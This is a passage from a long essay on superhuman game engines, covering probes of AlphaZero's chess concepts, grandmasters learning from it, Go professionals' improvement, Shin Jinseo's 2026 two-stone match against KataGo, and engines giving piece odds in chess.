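DeepMind's 2017 paper calls AlphaZero's search arguably more "human-like" because it concentrates on fewer moves. According to DeepMind's 2018 account, a grandmaster considers hundreds of positions per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and traditional engines such as Stockfish tens of millions. AlphaZero is therefore closer to a grandmaster than Stockfish is, but it still examines about a hundred times as many positions as a grandmaster does.

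"Intuitive" can also have a definite meaning. When Deep Blue offered Kasparov a pawn in 1996, it had already calculated that it would win the pawn back. AlphaZero sometimes gives up material for benefits that come much later, presumably too late for its search to confirm them, so it has to rely on its network's estimate that its active pieces make up for the lost material. Grandmasters mean roughly the same thing by an intuitive sacrifice.

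Words such as "daring" are harder to defend. A human who sacrifices a piece without seeing how the attack will end knows that it may fail, and has to overcome some reluctance. AlphaZero plays the sacrifice, as it would a quiet retreat, because its search rates the move highest. Users can even adjust Leela's apparent temperament. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, discusses a setting called contempt, which makes Leela keep the position tense even if the best move would simplify it. His notes on these games mostly describe concrete habits. For example, Leela uses its pawns to restrict enemy pieces, and exchanges the opponent's active pieces even when it has fewer pieces itself. A student could look for these habits in other games, or try to copy them.

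### What it takes to understand a move

Anyone watching a game with an engine's evaluation on the screen can now recognise a good move. The New Atlantis observes that amateurs may know the best move better than the grandmasters who are playing, but can't explain the logic behind it. Professionals can also copy an engine's moves, and often prepare the first fifteen or more before a game. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the world's best players, warned that people who rely too much on engine analysis may find their brain "will not switch on" during a game.

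Copying a stronger player's moves works until the opponent does something unexpected. A player who knows why a move works should be able to find similar moves in new positions and say what change in the position would make the move bad. Checking for these abilities is a stricter test of an explanation than asking whether it sounds convincing.

### Looking for human concepts inside AlphaZero

The New Atlantis reports that Hassabis called AlphaZero's way of valuing a rook against a knight a "black box". "We don't actually know," he said. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, partly opened the box. Their method was to look for familiar chess concepts in the numbers that the network computes, layer by layer, on the way to its answer. To find out whether the network registers that a player still has both bishops, for instance, they would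 proceed as follows:

1. Take up to 100,000 positions from human games and mark those in which the player has both bishops.
2. Feed each position to the network and record the numbers in one of its layers.
3. Find the weighted sum of these numbers that best predicts the marks. This formula is called a probe.
4. Test the probe on positions that played no part in fitting it.
5. Repeat this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training.

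If a probe does much better on the trained network than on the bare board position or an untrained network, training has made the concept easier to extract. The researchers tested 116 concepts of their own and the components of the hand-written evaluation in an older Stockfish. The probes predicted many of them well, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Most were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps, after which the probes' accuracy rose rapidly.

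To address Hassabis's question, the team separately tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights on each piece in this prediction were close to the values that beginners learn. On average, then, the network values a rook against a knight much as people do.

This and the claim that AlphaZero gives less weight to material can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The ratio of a rook's value to a knight's doesn't measure how much either piece counts compared with an exposed king. An average over 100,000 positions from human games also gives little weight to the unusual positions in which a sacrifice works. When the researchers added other concepts to the prediction, material and space mattered early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility became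 important later.

Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion, who co-wrote the paper, provided a good test of explanation after the fact when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, that the one from 32,000 evaluated it well, and that the one from 64,000 differed mainly in how it handled king safety. The probes and weights suggest that AlphaZero learned these concepts in much the same order. But in its original training AlphaZero needed about 300,000 steps to overtake Stockfish, so Kramnik was explaining differences between unfinished versions. His success doesn't show that he could explain the final version's best moves.

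A probe can also find a concept that the network doesn't use. Stockfish's "imbalance" component, for example, scores particular combinations of pieces. The researchers could predict this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of the main network, and imbalance had almost no influence on the estimate of the result. They also studied the network without its search, so they were explaining its initial assessment of a position rather than the moves AlphaZero finally plays.

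The probes generally stopped improving about halfway through the network, and the researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones.

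Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift toward "alien" representations. McGrath and colleagues mention a less exotic possibility for AlphaZero. The later layers may be choosing a move, and once the network has taken control of the centre into account, it no longer needs to keep a record of it. Lomasov and colleagues also note that the network they studied dropped from a rating of 2750 to nearly amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. It had apparently learned much that was specific to ordinary chess, so its knowledge didn't fully carry over to new positions either.

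McGrath and colleagues also found that some of AlphaZero's apparent preferences were due to chance. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, a knight move and a pawn move, which experts today consider equally good. The team trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. Two of the resulting networks gave the knight move about 90% of the probability, and the other two gave nearly as much to the pawn move. A commentator who knew only one of these networks might have mistaken the effect of its random starting point for a personality.

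### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Finding human concepts in AlphaZero doesn't show whether people can learn its other concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas absent from human games and teach them to four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles.

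They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. When AlphaZero considers a move, its search produces a line that it prefers and others that it rejects. The researchers looked for a direction along which every position in the preferred line scored at least as high as the corresponding position in the rejected ones. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This gave them a large number of candidates, which they reduced in two steps:

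- **Can another program learn it?** They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of the concept and tested it on new examples. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both steps, but "new" here has a narrow, statistical meaning. In the layer the researchers used for many of the concepts, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and human games in 7,857, a difference of only 5%.

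Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
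| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, and they couldn't have done so by memorising solutions, because the second set of puzzles was new. But they still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

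The paper overstates the strength of its evidence. It reports an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the improvement seven standard errors above zero. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, so the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the improvement less than three standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence that the grandmasters did better the second time.

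The improvement is weaker evidence that the grandmasters had learned the concepts. The study had no comparison group that took the second test without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier by chance, or the grandmasters may have learned from the first set to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call their study a proof of concept. They doubt that such experienced players would easily start looking for strange moves, but a grandmaster who has just seen a dozen surprising solutions would surely be less inclined to choose the natural move in the next puzzle.

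One of the puzzles shows how a move can be explained. The grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square in front of the king (9.Be3). AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal (9.Bg5), which invited Black to attack it with a pawn (9...h6), and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour matters a few moves later, though it looks like a waste of time, because AlphaZero is then ready to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn's move has left Black's king vulnerable, whereas White would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

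A club player can follow this explanation. It includes a change that would make the sacrifice fail, and anyone can check that on a board. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzle has in common with another example of the same concept, in which White pushes a pawn away from its own king to open the position. They could explain each plan but couldn't put the shared idea into words. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

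Some players noticed AlphaZero's move but misjudged it, a failure that had little to do with understanding. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes players who mentioned the move in their comments but chose another. They may have rejected AlphaZero's move because it broke a rule that usually serves them well.

### What Go professionals learned

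Go offers a much larger sample because professionals have recorded their games for generations, and superhuman engines also appeared at a known time. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the first 60 moves of each game, more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021.

Researchers used the engine KataGo to estimate a professional's chance of winning after the move they played and after the move KataGo rated best. If the professional's move gave a chance three percentage points lower, it scored 97%. The average quality of professionals' moves hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

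The researchers also identified the novel move in each game, meaning the first one that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. After superhuman engines arrived, professionals left the known paths earlier. The regression results imply the following differences, in percentage points of winning chance:

| | Before superhuman engines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |
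| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Professionals' novel moves have improved more than their other moves. They used to be about 0.6 points worse than the others and are now only 0.1 points worse. The paper's title goes further and says that AI can improve decisions *by* increasing novelty. Shin and colleagues acknowledge they have not established that novelty caused the improvement. Professionals may simply have become better at judging which unfamiliar moves were safe to try.

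Some of the improvement came from copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human games and found a steep increase since 2017 in how often people chose the same move as an engine. But Shin and colleagues present several results that memorisation alone can't easily explain:

- Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice.
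- It rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that is new to both players.
- It rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves.
- Novelty still increased after the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the older games, so that moves first found by engines would no longer count as new.

These results rule out that professionals only memorised exact sequences, but they don't quite show that the professionals knew why the new moves worked. A player can copy a pattern, such as an early invasion of the corner, and use it in many new positions because it usually turns out well. Such a player would score better, especially since the scores are based on KataGo's own evaluations. Distinguishing a useful habit from understanding would require testing professionals on positions where the pattern looks right but fails.

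Better evidence that engines caused the improvement comes from a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines. *Computers and chess masters*, an article on AI and elite performance, reports that these players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The comparison isn't perfect, because soldiers may also have had less time to study. The same article reports that younger players gained much more than older ones, and that the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017. Professionals could study AlphaGo's games against Lee from March 2016, but they improved noticeably only once they could check their own moves with an engine.

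## How far the best Go players are from perfect play

Engines helped professionals improve and also let people test an old belief about how much better they could get. Go players used to ask how many handicap stones a top professional would need for an even match against the God of Go, an imagined opponent who never makes a mistake. In Korea, the traditional name for the ninth and highest dan rank means "the one who entered the realm of gods". According to Go Magic's *The Twilight of the Gods*, most players of that rank sincerely believed they could compete with God with a small handicap.

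### Two, three or four stones

Estimates of the gap between the best Go players and perfect play usually range from two to four stones, and some are much better sourced than others. Go Magic says professionals generally put the gap at two stones. It attributes that estimate to Go Seigen, who dominated Japanese Go in the mid-20th century, and to Lee Sedol.

The estimate that top professionals are three stones from perfect play is mostly hearsay. On a Go forum, hyperpape recounts an "old anecdote" that a top professional said something like "I can play God on three stones". Another member thought that Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese player of the 1970s, had "allegedly" said it. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength* (BobMyers, 2005) repeats a quotation from a book by Bruce Wilcox, an early Go programmer, that most estimates place God three ranks above the top professionals. Wilcox presumably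 means amateur ranks, which are about one stone apart, because professional ranks are much closer together.

The four-stone figure comes from the same quotation, in which an unnamed professional reportedly said that he wouldn't bet his life against God with a smaller handicap. Someone whose life depends on the result wants to be almost certain of winning, so a player who needs two or three stones for an even match could sensibly ask for four.

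BobMyers tried to replace the anecdotes with a calculation:

1. Commentators often point out a move that would have won the game for the loser. He assumed that they can do this for half of all lost games.
2. A player who had the benefit of such analysis during the game would win 75% of games against an equal opponent, the original 50% plus half of the rest.
3. He assumed that a player who is one stone stronger wins 67% of even games, and one who is two stones stronger wins 83%. A score of 75% then corresponds to about 1.5 stones.
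4. He guessed that God is three times as far above professionals as their own analysis is, which gives 4.5 stones.

Another participant, who had watched a year and a half of professional commentary on Japanese television, objected to the first step. He wrote that commentators often find improvements but rarely find a clear win, and that they could usually improve the winner's earlier moves as well. The fourth step is a bigger problem, because the factor of three is a guess about how far away perfect play is, which is what the calculation was supposed to find out.

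### What a stone is worth

Converting stones into points makes it easier to compare these answers with later results. A two-stone game starts as if White had passed after Black's first move and Black had played again, and White gets only half a point of komi. Morse, the Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed, counts this as an advantage of one and a half moves, or about 18.5 points.

psygo, in *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, collected KataGo's estimates for larger handicaps:

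| Handicap | Black's lead in points | Who is supposed to have named it | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stones | 18.4 | Go Seigen, Lee Sedol | Both named in a later memoir |
| Three stones | 32.1 | Otake Hideo | Forum hearsay |
| Four stones | 47.3 | A professional betting his life | Unnamed, at third hand |

In the smallest traditional handicap, the weaker player takes Black without giving komi, which is worth about seven points. "One stone" can therefore mean either this handicap or a whole extra move, worth about 14 points.

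### Master and Ke Jie

Around New Year 2017, DeepMind secretly put a new version of AlphaGo on two Asian Go servers, mostly under the name Master. It played 60 fast games against leading professionals and won them all. If the professionals had had a 5% chance of winning each game, they would have lost all 60 less than one time in twenty. A 5% chance corresponds to a gap of about 500 Elo points, so Master was probably at least that much stronger than they were, and the results set no upper limit on the gap.

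Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, was among those who lost to Master. In March 2016 he had written that AlphaGo couldn't defeat him. After the Master games, he wrote that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong after thousands of years of practice, and that perhaps nobody had touched even the edge of the truth of Go.

Ke Jie lost a three-game match to AlphaGo in May 2017. Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reports that he tugged his hair and laid his head on the table towards the end of the second game. According to the American Go Association, he said afterwards that he had been very close to winning in the middle of that game, but then got excited and made stupid moves. He also called the new AlphaGo "100 percent perfection".

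Morse doesn't think Ke could have won a game. AlphaGo wasn't perfect either. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, had beaten the Master version by 89 games to 11. With a fractional komi, perfect play wins for one of the two colours, so a perfect player would have won at least the 50 games it played with that colour. Ke had first underestimated AlphaGo by placing it below himself, and fourteen months later he overestimated it by treating its play as perfect.

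### Engines that give two stones

Handicap games can show how large the gap is between engines and professionals, which even games no longer could. The Chinese company Tencent had its engine FineArt play professionals online and give them handicap stones. *FineArt playing on Fox with 2-4 Handicaps* (youngpro, 2017) gives early results for two accounts. One won 68 games and lost 22 (76%), and the other won 19 and lost 12 (61%).

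After an upgrade in January 2018, FineArt won 30 of 34 games in which professionals took two stones, according to the International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*. Ke, who lost in 77 moves, admitted that FineArt was as strong as he was even after giving him two stones. Its lead over a top professional was now as large as the gap that Lee and Go Seigen had estimated between themselves and God.

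Morse's figures for FineArt are similar. He says it wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals, slightly less against the very best and slightly more against average ones. But these are casual games with a minute per move, which probably exaggerates the gap, because short time limits weaken people's play more than an engine's.

A score of 90% means that two stones aren't enough for an even match. How many would be enough depends on how much each extra stone helps. If one more stone raises Black's chance of winning from 50% to 83%, as an American rating system reportedly assumes, these professionals would need about 1.4 more stones, or 3.4 in all. With BobMyers's lower figure of 67%, they'd need about five in all. The first assumption is probably more accurate for professionals, who play more consistently than amateurs and waste less of a handicap.

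There is little direct evidence at three stones. The early FineArt results mix handicaps of two to four stones. DeepMind said in 2017 that Master could give three stones to the version that had beaten Lee, but a program trained on even games may handle extra stones badly. Wu, the creator of KataGo, seems to have had the same worry about his own program. In the forum thread *KataGo : How many stones ?*, he warns that tests between programs probably overestimate the handicap an engine could give a professional, because KataGo didn't yet know how to play safe with extra stones, whereas a professional would.

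Results at higher handicaps also depend on how well the human plays. Participants in *Anyone else looking forward to this?*, a thread on another Go site, discuss a contest in which the human side lost with five stones but won with four. One complains that the losers made mistakes typical of weak amateurs.

Humans occasionally won in more formal settings. The Chinese professional Li Qincheng beat FineArt with a two-stone handicap in November 2018, though Uberdude, in *Li Qincheng beats FineArt taking 2 stones in TWT* (2018), thought that one game proved little. In December 2019, Lee Sedol played the Korean engine HanDol with a handicap that Smith (2019), in *Human vs AI handicap go*, describes as one extra move. Lee unexpectedly won the first game, then lost the second, which he played without the handicap, and the third.

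### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

For years, no top professional played a handicap match against an engine with a serious prize and plenty of thinking time. Two Korean businessmen who were fans of Go paid for such a match in July 2026. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. Morse considers him the strongest human player in history.

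KataGo began as a one-person project. Like AlphaZero, it learned by playing against itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that a week of training on several dozen graphics processors brought it to the level of a strong professional or slightly beyond. Since then, it has trained for years on volunteers' computers.

The Yangcheng Evening News's *Korean 9-Dan Shin Jinseo Overcomes the AI KataGo!* (2026) reports that Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, whereas KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. According to Morse, the organisers also left off KataGo's handicap mode, which makes it play more aggressively against weaker opponents.

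Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the match. Guancha's *Given Two Stones, the World's Top-Ranked Korean Player Beats AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that a single win would have counted as a success. Shin had hoped to win all three games. After losing the first, he thought even one win would be hard, but he won the next two.

| Game | Date | Result | Points lost from a lead of 18.5 |
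|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | More than 18.5 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 7 |

Go players underestimated the engine in 2016 and the human player ten years later, although their later forecast was reasonable given FineArt's results. If Shin had had only a 10% chance of winning each game, he would have won at least two of the three less than 3% of the time.

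Three games are too few to establish his real chances, however. Even with about a 14% chance of winning each game, he would win at least two of the three more than one time in twenty. The best guess from this match is that two stones made the contest between Shin and KataGo roughly even under these conditions. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap, so readers could easily think Shin had become the stronger player.

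### The odd move in game 1

KataGo opened the first game with a high approach to a corner from three spaces away. Morse said this move is extremely rare for KataGo in its normal mode, and at first assumed the organisers had switched on handicap mode.

To prepare KataGo for handicap games, its developers had it play against copies of itself that could search fewer continuations. The copy with more search learned that it could get away with moves an equal opponent would punish. In handicap mode, KataGo plays as if it had this kind of advantage. Strong human players who give a handicap often do something similar, choosing unusual moves to lead the opponent into unfamiliar positions.

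Shin apparently drew the same conclusion. As Morse remembers an interview with him, Shin thought the move meant that KataGo would try to exploit him instead of looking for the best moves. He became too defensive. When he fell behind where he wanted to be, he overcompensated by going into the centre and starting a fight, which he lost. Shin resigned after 245 moves (Lee Bok-jin, *Ten Years After Lee Sedol*, 2026).

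If handicap mode was off, Shin had inferred a plan that didn't exist. KataGo is slightly random in which moves it examines further, so it could have arrived at the move by chance, but Morse calls this "astoundingly unlikely" and doesn't know what happened.

The story resembles that of Deep Blue's random rook move, which Kasparov's team took for deep foresight. Kasparov denied that the move had affected his later play, while Shin reportedly said that his reading of KataGo's move had affected his. Shin's case is therefore the better example of how misreading a move can hurt a player's game, though it depends on Morse's memory of the interview.

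### Spending the lead

Shin planned to give KataGo as few opportunities as possible in the other games. In game 2 he steered into the flying knife, a long opening sequence that fills much of one corner. The more of the board the players settle while the score stays the same, the fewer chances the weaker player has left to lose points. Shin could play the sequence from memory because he had studied it with KataGo.

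The fighting started later anyway. Shin told reporters that at one point he thought he was losing, but he calmed down and found the right move. The game took almost five hours. *Shin Jinseo Overtakes AI with Two Stones* (Cheon Byung-hyuk, 2026) reports that the win made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

According to the Yangcheng Evening News, such fights are so unpleasant because when an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent assumes that it has already worked everything out. Yudkowsky recommended this attitude to spectators of the AlphaGo match, and it is usually correct. But a player who always defers to the engine can't punish its mistakes. Morse thinks that some of KataGo's moves in this fight reduced its chances, and people who let their own copies think for longer found different moves.

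Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo throughout the match. Shin's difficulty was in choosing between two completely different continuations he had worked out, in which he would win by perhaps seven or nine points. KataGo is much more accurate at that kind of judgement. People usually assume the opposite, that computers are better at calculation and humans are better at judgement.

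Game 3 was calmer. Shin built a large area of influence from the top of the board to the centre, turned it into territory and kept recounting the score until the end. He said afterwards that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI. Edaily's *"I Played My Own Go Rather Than Imitate AI"* (2026) reports that he would like less favourable terms next time.

### What a loss of seven points means

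Shin started game 3 with a lead of 18.5 points and won by 11.5, so he lost seven points over the game. Cheon's *Shin Jinseo Beats KataGo in the Final Game* (2026) reports that the game lasted 221 moves. Shin made about 110 of them, so he lost an average of 0.06 points per move. Morse says he would not call any move a mistake.

Taking Black without komi is worth about seven points. Morse points out that Shin could therefore, on paper, have played a close game with that handicap alone. He immediately adds that he doesn't believe it, and there are good reasons not to:

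- Seven points is a net figure. If Shin lost twelve and KataGo lost five, the result would be the same.
- Game 3 was his best result. In game 2 he lost 14 points, and in game 1 he lost more than his whole lead.
- KataGo was not playing to make things difficult for him. In its normal mode, its search assumes an opponent about as good as itself, so it doesn't look for moves that only a weaker player would get wrong.

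On the other hand, Shin deliberately gave up some points to simplify the position, as AlphaGo had done when it was ahead. With a smaller lead, he would have kept some of those points but faced more complicated positions, where he might have lost more.

An engine's evaluation can also be misleading in a handicap game. According to Guancha, the evaluation at the start of game 3 put Shin's chance of winning at 99%. Professionals with the same two stones had won only about 10% of their games against FineArt. The figures differ because the 99% assumes that the player goes on to play as well as the engine.

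The sponsors intend to repeat the match every year against the top-ranked player. Morse expects that next time they may turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it think during its opponent's turns, with the handicap still at two stones. That would better measure how large a handicap KataGo can give.

### How far KataGo is from perfection

KataGo doesn't play perfectly, so even an exact figure for the gap between it and Shin would not show how far Shin is from perfect play. Morse believes KataGo is "within one full stone of perfection", by which he means about 14 points per game. He is also inclined to believe, with less confidence, that the gap is only about seven points.

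His main reason is how KataGo plays against itself and other top engines. A one-point mistake is almost severe for Shin, but these engines mostly lose tenths of a point at a time and can barely beat each other. Morse once thought KataGo had missed a clever move some fifty moves ahead. The person who had run the game checked the data, which showed that KataGo had found the move but allowed it anyway, as the most complicated way to try to avoid a one-point loss.

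Someone in the forum thread *Strength as error distribution* gave a similar figure, guessing that the top engines lose about ten points per game in total. Another participant thought this was too low, and pointed out that any such estimate depends on how long the engine has to think, since KataGo at 20 seconds a move is further from perfect play than KataGo at ten minutes.

Close games between engines are weak evidence of nearly perfect play. Top professionals also played close games for centuries, many of them decided by half a point. Players whose errors are similar in size produce close games at any level of skill. Engines that learned by similar methods may also misjudge the same positions, and then neither would punish the other's mistakes.

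The size of the mistakes is better evidence, but KataGo's own evaluations supply the measurement. If KataGo misjudges a position, it may count a serious mistake as a loss of a tenth of a point. Nobody has an independent standard for the full board. lightvector, in *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, distinguishes between small boards, for which the perfect komi is probably known, and larger ones, for which there is only KataGo's opinion. (lightvector is the name under which Wu posts.)

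Researchers do have an exact standard for some endgames. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) compares engines with perfect play in chess and Go. In the Go positions, most of the board already belongs securely to one player or the other, so a program can solve the remaining fights completely. The comparison can reveal mistakes that self-play would hide, but it doesn't measure how many points KataGo loses in the opening and middle game.

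KataGo also makes known errors. In his commentaries Shin sometimes rejects its recommendation and gives a move that he thinks is correct. Morse expects that KataGo misplays many other kinds of position besides the famous one that amateurs could exploit. His estimate is for a perfect player who doesn't know where those positions are. An opponent that did know could steer towards them and win by much more.

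A perfect player could also be surprisingly bad at giving handicaps. A participant in *How much stronger can AI be?* argues that a perfect player facing five extra stones would see that it can't win against correct replies. As in chess, it may then have no reason to choose moves that its opponent would find difficult. The professionals who imagined playing God were presumably thinking of an opponent that would choose such moves.

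One piece of evidence supports Morse. In 2018 Ke Jie considered himself roughly even with FineArt when given a two-stone handicap, and in 2026 Shin was roughly even with KataGo at the same handicap. If the engines of 2018 had been many stones short of perfect play, one might expect eight more years of development to have widened the gap considerably. But professionals had also improved by 2026, Shin is stronger than Ke was, and his match was much slower, so this is only a hint that the engines are approaching perfect play.

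### Were the old estimates too low?

A player's distance from perfect play is roughly the player's distance from the engine plus the engine's distance from perfect play. Shin's median result in his three games was a 14-point loss. For other professionals, the earlier estimate of 3.4 stones corresponds to about 38 points.

| | To the engine | From the engine to perfect play (Morse) | Total | As a handicap |
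|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin, slow games | 14 points | 7–14 points | 21–28 points | Between two and three stones |
| Other professionals, fast games | 38 points | 7–14 points | 45–52 points | About four stones |

The totals are approximate. A perfect opponent might put players under more pressure than an engine does, and the 38 points come from FineArt, which may have been weaker than today's KataGo. The totals also depend heavily on Morse's estimate. If KataGo is 30 points from perfect play, even Shin would need between three and four stones.

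On these figures, the answer of two stones was probably too low by one or two stones. Lee and Go Seigen had no engines to learn from, and it would be surprising if they had been closer to perfect play than Shin. The three stones attributed to Otake look more accurate, and the four stones that one professional wanted if his life were at stake might only have made the game even.

An error of one or two stones is reasonable for people who had never seen anyone play better than themselves. They knew from experience what a stone was worth between players of different strengths and how many mistakes they found when reviewing their own games. Players may also have made many other estimates and later remembered the sensible ones.

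Professionals who said they would need a handicap of two or three stones against God were admitting that God would nearly always beat them in an even game. hyperpape notes that three stones is worth more than 400 Elo points at the top professional level, so a player who needed that many against God would expect to win fewer than one even game in ten.

They were much further off about who would reach that level, and when. In early 2016 Lee thought that he could give AlphaGo two stones and that God could give him two, which put the program four stones below perfect play. Two years later FineArt was giving two stones to the world's top-ranked player and winning.

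## Chess with missing pieces: how large a handicap an engine can give

In Go, a two-stone handicap made Shin Jinseo and KataGo roughly equal. In chess, the engine gives a handicap by starting with missing pieces, and experts' views of how many it can give up have changed a great deal in ten years. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who helped develop the engine Komodo, recalled in March 2025 what he and others used to believe. In blitz games of three minutes plus two seconds a move (3'+2"), the best engine of 2015 was about even with an ordinary grandmaster if it started without a knight (knight odds). Some people might have imagined an engine giving rook odds one day, but queen odds "would have been taken as a joke". In slow games, an engine could barely give knight odds to a player rated 2100.

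When Kaufman wrote this, a version of Leela Chess Zero playing without its queen was already beating many titled players in blitz. He concluded that chess is more complicated than he and his colleagues had thought.

### An ordinary engine without a piece

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, rates Stockfish 14 at 3549, about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen, who could therefore expect a little under two points in a hundred even games.

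Without a knight, however, engines used to lose to grandmasters much weaker than Carlsen. David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at knight odds. Kaufman (2024), in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, reports that Ben Finegold, Eugene Perelshteyn and Anthony Wirig each scored 67% against a later version, Komodo Dragon, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. If an ordinary grandmaster is rated about 2500, those three results put Dragon without its knight at about 2380, more than 1,000 points below its rating with all its pieces.

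titotal, a blogger with an estimated international rating of 1100, tried the same thing from much further down. By the Elo formula, titotal should win one even game in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14. Before describing the results, titotal invites readers to guess which pieces Stockfish would have to give up to make a contest of it.

Against an engine that started without its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten, by blundering a queen. He or she avoided gross errors and exchanged pieces whenever possible. When the engine gave up two bishops instead, the two sides were even over four games. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one.

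By the usual count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, so the difference looks odd. titotal's explanation is that a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. In the opening, Stockfish therefore fights with almost its full force. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, gives values for the pieces in the starting position, based on handicap games and measured against the loss of one particular pawn. They fit titotal's results much better:

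| Missing from Stockfish | Textbook value | Kaufman's value at the start | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 5 | 4 | About 2% |
| Two bishops | 6 | 7 | About 50% |
| Queen | 9 | 8 | About 90% |

In these experiments, Stockfish couldn't beat even a casual player when it started without its queen. That result doesn't extend to all superhuman engines, because Stockfish is not designed to play from a lost position.

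### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary engine chooses moves that hold up best against perfect replies, so in a lost position it may make moves that no person would consider. A reader of Kaufman's (2024) match announcement, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, asked why nobody used Stockfish or Komodo for these matches. Uri Blass answered with a position from an old game by the Soviet program Kaissa. Black can make a natural king move, which allows a forced checkmate that the opponent may overlook, or give up a rook for nothing. Most engines give up the rook because the game then lasts longer against perfect play.

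Kaufman replied that in a tournament he would probably play the king move immediately, since giving up the rook would feel like resigning. A 1% chance of saving the game is better than a 0.001% chance. An engine that starts without its queen is in a position like this from the first move, so it needs a way to tell which losing moves are hard for a person to punish.

The Leela volunteers began with the contempt setting, which keeps the position tense. It worked reasonably well for a missing knight. With larger handicaps the play quickly got worse, and Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the networks sometimes seemed to hallucinate missing bishops back onto the board. The developers then trained new networks for the purpose. Kaufman and another developer, Kolby McGowan, describe the procedure:

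1. They start from a strong existing Leela network, which saves millions of training games.
2. Leela plays 100,000 to 500,000 games with a piece missing, against networks that have learned to imitate human players.
3. The two sides never swap colours. The new network therefore learns how to play a piece down with one colour, and how a person is likely to reply with the other.
4. Kaufman tests the result against human-like networks of suitable strength before putting it online.

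A second improvement concerned the search. With Leela's normal search, looking further ahead helped only up to a point, after which the program played worse. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, measured this at queen odds against a fixed opponent and compared it with a new method:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with the normal search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
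| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

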